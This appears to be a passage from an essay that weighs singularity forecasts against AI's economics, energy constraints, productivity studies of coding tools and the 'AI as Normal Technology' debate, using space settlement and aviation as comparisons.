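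The founders also had very little to extrapolate from, only a few programs that solved small, tidy problems with methods that failed on larger ones. In 1982 Fortune used the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a program handle something simple and concluding that a thinking machine is on the way. The hardware was inadequate too, since Shannon noted in 1963 that simulated networks had at best a few thousand neurons. Forecasters in 2025, by contrast, had years of measurements and tended to discount them. Some of that caution may be an overcorrection for the well-remembered failures of the 1960s, but it is hard to separate from the ordinary habit of expecting unusual growth to slow.

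AI's success in mathematics could still prove as narrow as its success in chess. Computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics an unusually good subject for training AI, and success there may not carry over to work that is harder to grade. The comparison has limits, because Deep Blue was built for one game, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. But how well Claude's skill transfers has to be measured. AI's founders went wrong by assuming that skill in one area would transfer to others.

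The founders' record is most relevant to Kurzweil's date of 2029, because a machine that matches people at every task is the kind of thing that has always taken longer than its promoters expected. That record is a reason to put the date later, probably by many years if "every task" includes driving and housework. The recent record is more relevant to Good's mechanism, because an intelligence explosion needs only a machine that can do AI research. That research involves a great deal of programming and mathematics, subjects in which forecasters have recently underestimated progress. If such a machine were built, the 20 abilities would no longer be independent, because the machine could work on the missing ones.

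Skeptics therefore can't treat survey dates around 2050 as a safe lower limit. Believers can't simply subtract a few decades from those dates either, because the forecasters who were badly wrong about mathematics were right about output and jobs, and because Kurzweil's 2045 forecast concerns human life as a whole. The earliest date to check is Kokotajlo's, which is mid-2028 for automated coding.

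## Where AI differs from space settlement, and where it does not

An intelligence explosion would need years of funding first, which the space colonies never got. O'Neill's colonists would have had nothing to sell until they were building power stations in orbit, and a half-built colony would have been worthless. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next one.

### Customers, prices and budgets

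About 100 million people now pay for OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). They make up 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which puts the total at nearly 1.2 billion. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. By April, more than 1,000 businesses were each paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026).

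AI also differs from space settlement in unit costs. A Shuttle launch cost more than twenty times NASA's estimate, whereas the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply. The original ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-3.5. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the lowest price for a model that matched it on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Prices are still falling. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models.

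But customers don't keep buying the same level of ability, so their bills can rise quickly even while the price of any particular ability falls. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that put no limit on its developers' use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rose only about 1.7-fold, so the tool's cost per pull request rose about twelvefold. That figure probably overstates the increase in AI costs, because it leaves out Cursor, an older tool the company was phasing out.

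Apollo depended on Congress for funding, but most of the money for AI is private. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) finds that five technology companies' capital spending, largely on data centers, now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. Investment in data centers reached $565 billion in 2025, more than twenty times NASA's annual budget. When Nixon turned down a Mars program, nobody else could pay for it, but if one AI company gives up, its rivals can continue.

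But private investors can lose confidence in all of them at once. In October, shares of Nvidia, Oracle and other companies that supply AI developers fell on news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought. According to CzechCrunch, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in the fall, but cut its target to $20 billion and raised less than half the original amount.

### Bodies, substitutes and "good enough"

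Radiation and low gravity are no obstacle to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Human bodies matter much more to Kurzweil's singularity, in which people merge with their machines. Developers would have to test any brain implant on living people, and even with a faster computer they couldn't find out within a week whether it is safe for twenty years.

People are often a cheaper substitute for AI, as solar panels in the desert were for O'Neill's power satellites. Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report that some executives now want to hire more people because of AI's costs and limitations, which is good evidence that AI is not yet the better choice for many jobs. But human labor is unlikely to get steadily cheaper the way solar panels did.

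A cheaper AI may be a more serious competitor. Some companies are looking for alternatives to Claude because of its price. If they switched, the most advanced developers would have less money for the next model, though AI as a product would not be set back.

Supersonic airliners lost out to ordinary ones that were good enough, and the same could happen to AI. OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September, but customers were much less enthusiastic about GPT-6.2. By the end of November, annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile article based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Two months is a short time, though, and many customers seem to have chosen a rival's product rather than stopped caring about quality. OpenAI's share of business spending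 on the two companies rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s.

AI developers are also customers for their own products. They have a reason to want better models even if everyone else is satisfied, because a better model can help build the next one, whereas a faster airliner never did much to help Boeing design an even faster one.

### Spending ahead of income

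| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion (November) | $65 billion (July) |
| Computing and infrastructure to pay for | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | at least $518 billion |

The two losses are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's includes the shares it gives employees and OpenAI's leaves out $2.6 billion of them. Including those shares, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. OpenAI's computing bill equals fifteen years of sales at its current rate of revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that investors expect Anthropic's annualized revenue to reach about $74 billion by the end of the year. At that rate, Anthropic's commitments would equal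 seven years of sales.

These plans only make sense if revenue keeps growing very fast. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's figure. If its annualized revenue is still $50 billion in January, it would have to grow by a steady 12 percent every month, reaching about $190 billion by December, to meet that target. Even the current figures are less certain than they appear. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion because they used Anthropic's counting method, which differs from OpenAI's.

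In documents from the spring, OpenAI expected to lose $85 billion in 2028 and not to have positive cash flow until after 2030. O'Neill asked investors to wait 24 years, and his plan was similarly sensitive to delay. But a colony program that ran out of money halfway would have left its backers with a mining camp on the Moon. An AI developer in the same position would still have a model to sell, although it might not be able to afford to build a better one.

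### Power, chips and voters

In November the IEA projected that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double the 485 terawatt-hours that Enlit gives for 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI facilities account for about 75 percent of the increase. Reaching 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 requires growth of about 16 percent a year, slightly less than the 17 percent growth in 2025.

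The International Energy Agency (IEA) says delays in connecting data centers to the grid are holding back growth, as are shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging (the step that joins chips into a working processor). It expects the supply shortages to last several years. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centers would need far more power than the peak demand the grids can now support, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build all of them.

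The largest AI facilities have been growing at a pace that can't last. The IEA tracks 93 data centers built specifically for AI, and estimates that their capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. At that pace, it would reach 1,700 gigawatts by September 2030. Running constantly, the centers would use about half the electricity the IEA expects the world to use that year. The agency expects the 93 sites to reach about 50 gigawatts when complete.

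Equipment shortages do not mean that AI is about to reach a permanent limit. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* suggests that investment in chip factories and energy equipment could allow faster growth after 2030. A shortage of electrical transformers is more like the Shuttle's slow launch schedule than the speed of light, since money and time can fix it. It is still a good reason to doubt forecasts that need enormous amounts of new hardware by 2028. Shortages matter less for forecasts that depend on better software, at least if researchers can test their ideas on the chips they have.

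The public might also reject data centers. CzechCrunch reports that American voters clearly rejected their mass construction in November's congressional elections. Public objections to noise and pollution helped stop supersonic airliners, and a data center is at least as easy to block because it needs a site and a grid connection.

But AI can also be built in another country and serve the same customers from there. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued against extraordinary government controls in a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the main techniques for building AI are well known, that rival states can match the best systems within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. If the United States alone refused, it could probably delay a singularity by years, since the leading companies are there, but only a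 much wider refusal could prevent one. Companies can refuse too. OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra this fall because the model failed its safety standards.

### From more code to more software

A singularity in Kurzweil's sense requires AI to change human life, and researchers can measure how much of AI's ability translates into such change. The best evidence comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

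| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app stores but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have not found them yet.

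They explain the gap by weak links: someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that one is a very poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output Y depends on the AI's contribution X and human effort H like this:

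Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Raising X to 2.8 raises Y to 1.24, and making X infinite raises it only to 1.26. In this example, further improvement in AI adds little to Y until AI also takes over some of the human work.

The study covers little of the software that companies write for themselves, and it can't measure quality directly. It also isn't a randomized experiment, though the matched developers followed similar paths before one of them adopted AI.

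He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

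Pull requests per active developer reached twice their earlier level in the tenth month. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, and that the rest of the increase reflects company-wide changes. Two other statistical methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that builds up with practice. It is therefore more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

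Human review at the company also stopped being a bottleneck within months, partly because the company let AI do the reviewing. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but reversals miss many kinds of defect, so it is less clear whether the code is as good as before. The gains were much smaller in the company's old code than in its new projects.

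### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into four stages: developers find new methods, developers turn them into products, individuals begin to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. The last stage can be very slow. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories because owners had to redesign the whole building around many small motors instead of one central engine.

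The essay "AI as Normal Technology" discounts reports of rapid adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A later guide to the essay, in the newsletter of the same name, says that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people may not use a technology much even after it becomes available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

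Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities advance quickly, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count against their argument. They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles are outside the AI itself. For example, a new drug still needs trials on people, and societies won't allow unlimited experiments. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

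This makes their view hard to test. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025 and decline to describe 2035 or 2045. It is easier to check their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September, which makes that prediction look doubtful but doesn't quite refute it, since the contest was not against such teams in particular.

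The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals took years to approve earlier kinds of AI, but doctors started using ChatGPT on their own, and one study found that 76 percent had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap suggests that the surveys measured quite different things, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

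The group's stronger point is that AI companies can adopt their own models at once, because they face few regulations and know better than anyone how to use the product. An intelligence explosion would happen mostly inside those companies, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent it. Slow adoption could still delay Kurzweil's singularity past his predicted date, because his singularity requires everyone else's life to change as well.

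The journalist Derek Thompson, who asks whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), also accepts only part of the essay. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he agrees about the economy, where growth has been average and unemployment is below 5 percent, but not about the dangers. They concede that someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organizations to adapt. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. This is logically correct, as the early part of a hyperbola shows, but it gives no reason to expect the change. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI slowly takes over most human work, "normal" is the wrong word for it however long that takes.

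### Airliners and starships

In Idle Words, Cegłowski shows a chart of rising speeds from the 1960s and jokes that it pointed beyond jets to interstellar travel. When he flew from Warsaw to New York as a child in 1981, Warsaw had perhaps ten flights a day. Airlines now carry about five billion passengers a year. Aviation became one of the world's largest industries, but its growth did not bring interstellar travel any closer.

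AI's commercial success is only weak evidence of a coming singularity. Suppose someone gives a singularity by 2045 a 20 percent chance. They think an AI industry as large as today's was 90 percent likely if a singularity is coming, and 60 percent likely if AI will turn out more like aviation. The industry's size should then raise their estimate only to 27 percent. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research matters more, because an ordinary useful technology would be much less likely to produce it.

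But a missed date would not mean that AI itself had failed. If 2045 passes without a singularity, people may still use AI every day for programming, medicine and mathematics. Similarly, the 707 and Boeing's later stopgap, the 747, gave air travel most of its familiar features, including overhead bins and drink trolleys.

Investors could still lose a lot of money. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who welcomed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes the singularity as a kind of map that has guided investment and government policy. If the map is wrong, companies may have built far more data centers than the revenue from a merely useful technology can cover. Amazon has allowed for both outcomes by making $35 billion of the $50 billion it promised OpenAI this spring depend on OpenAI either reaching artificial general intelligence or going public.
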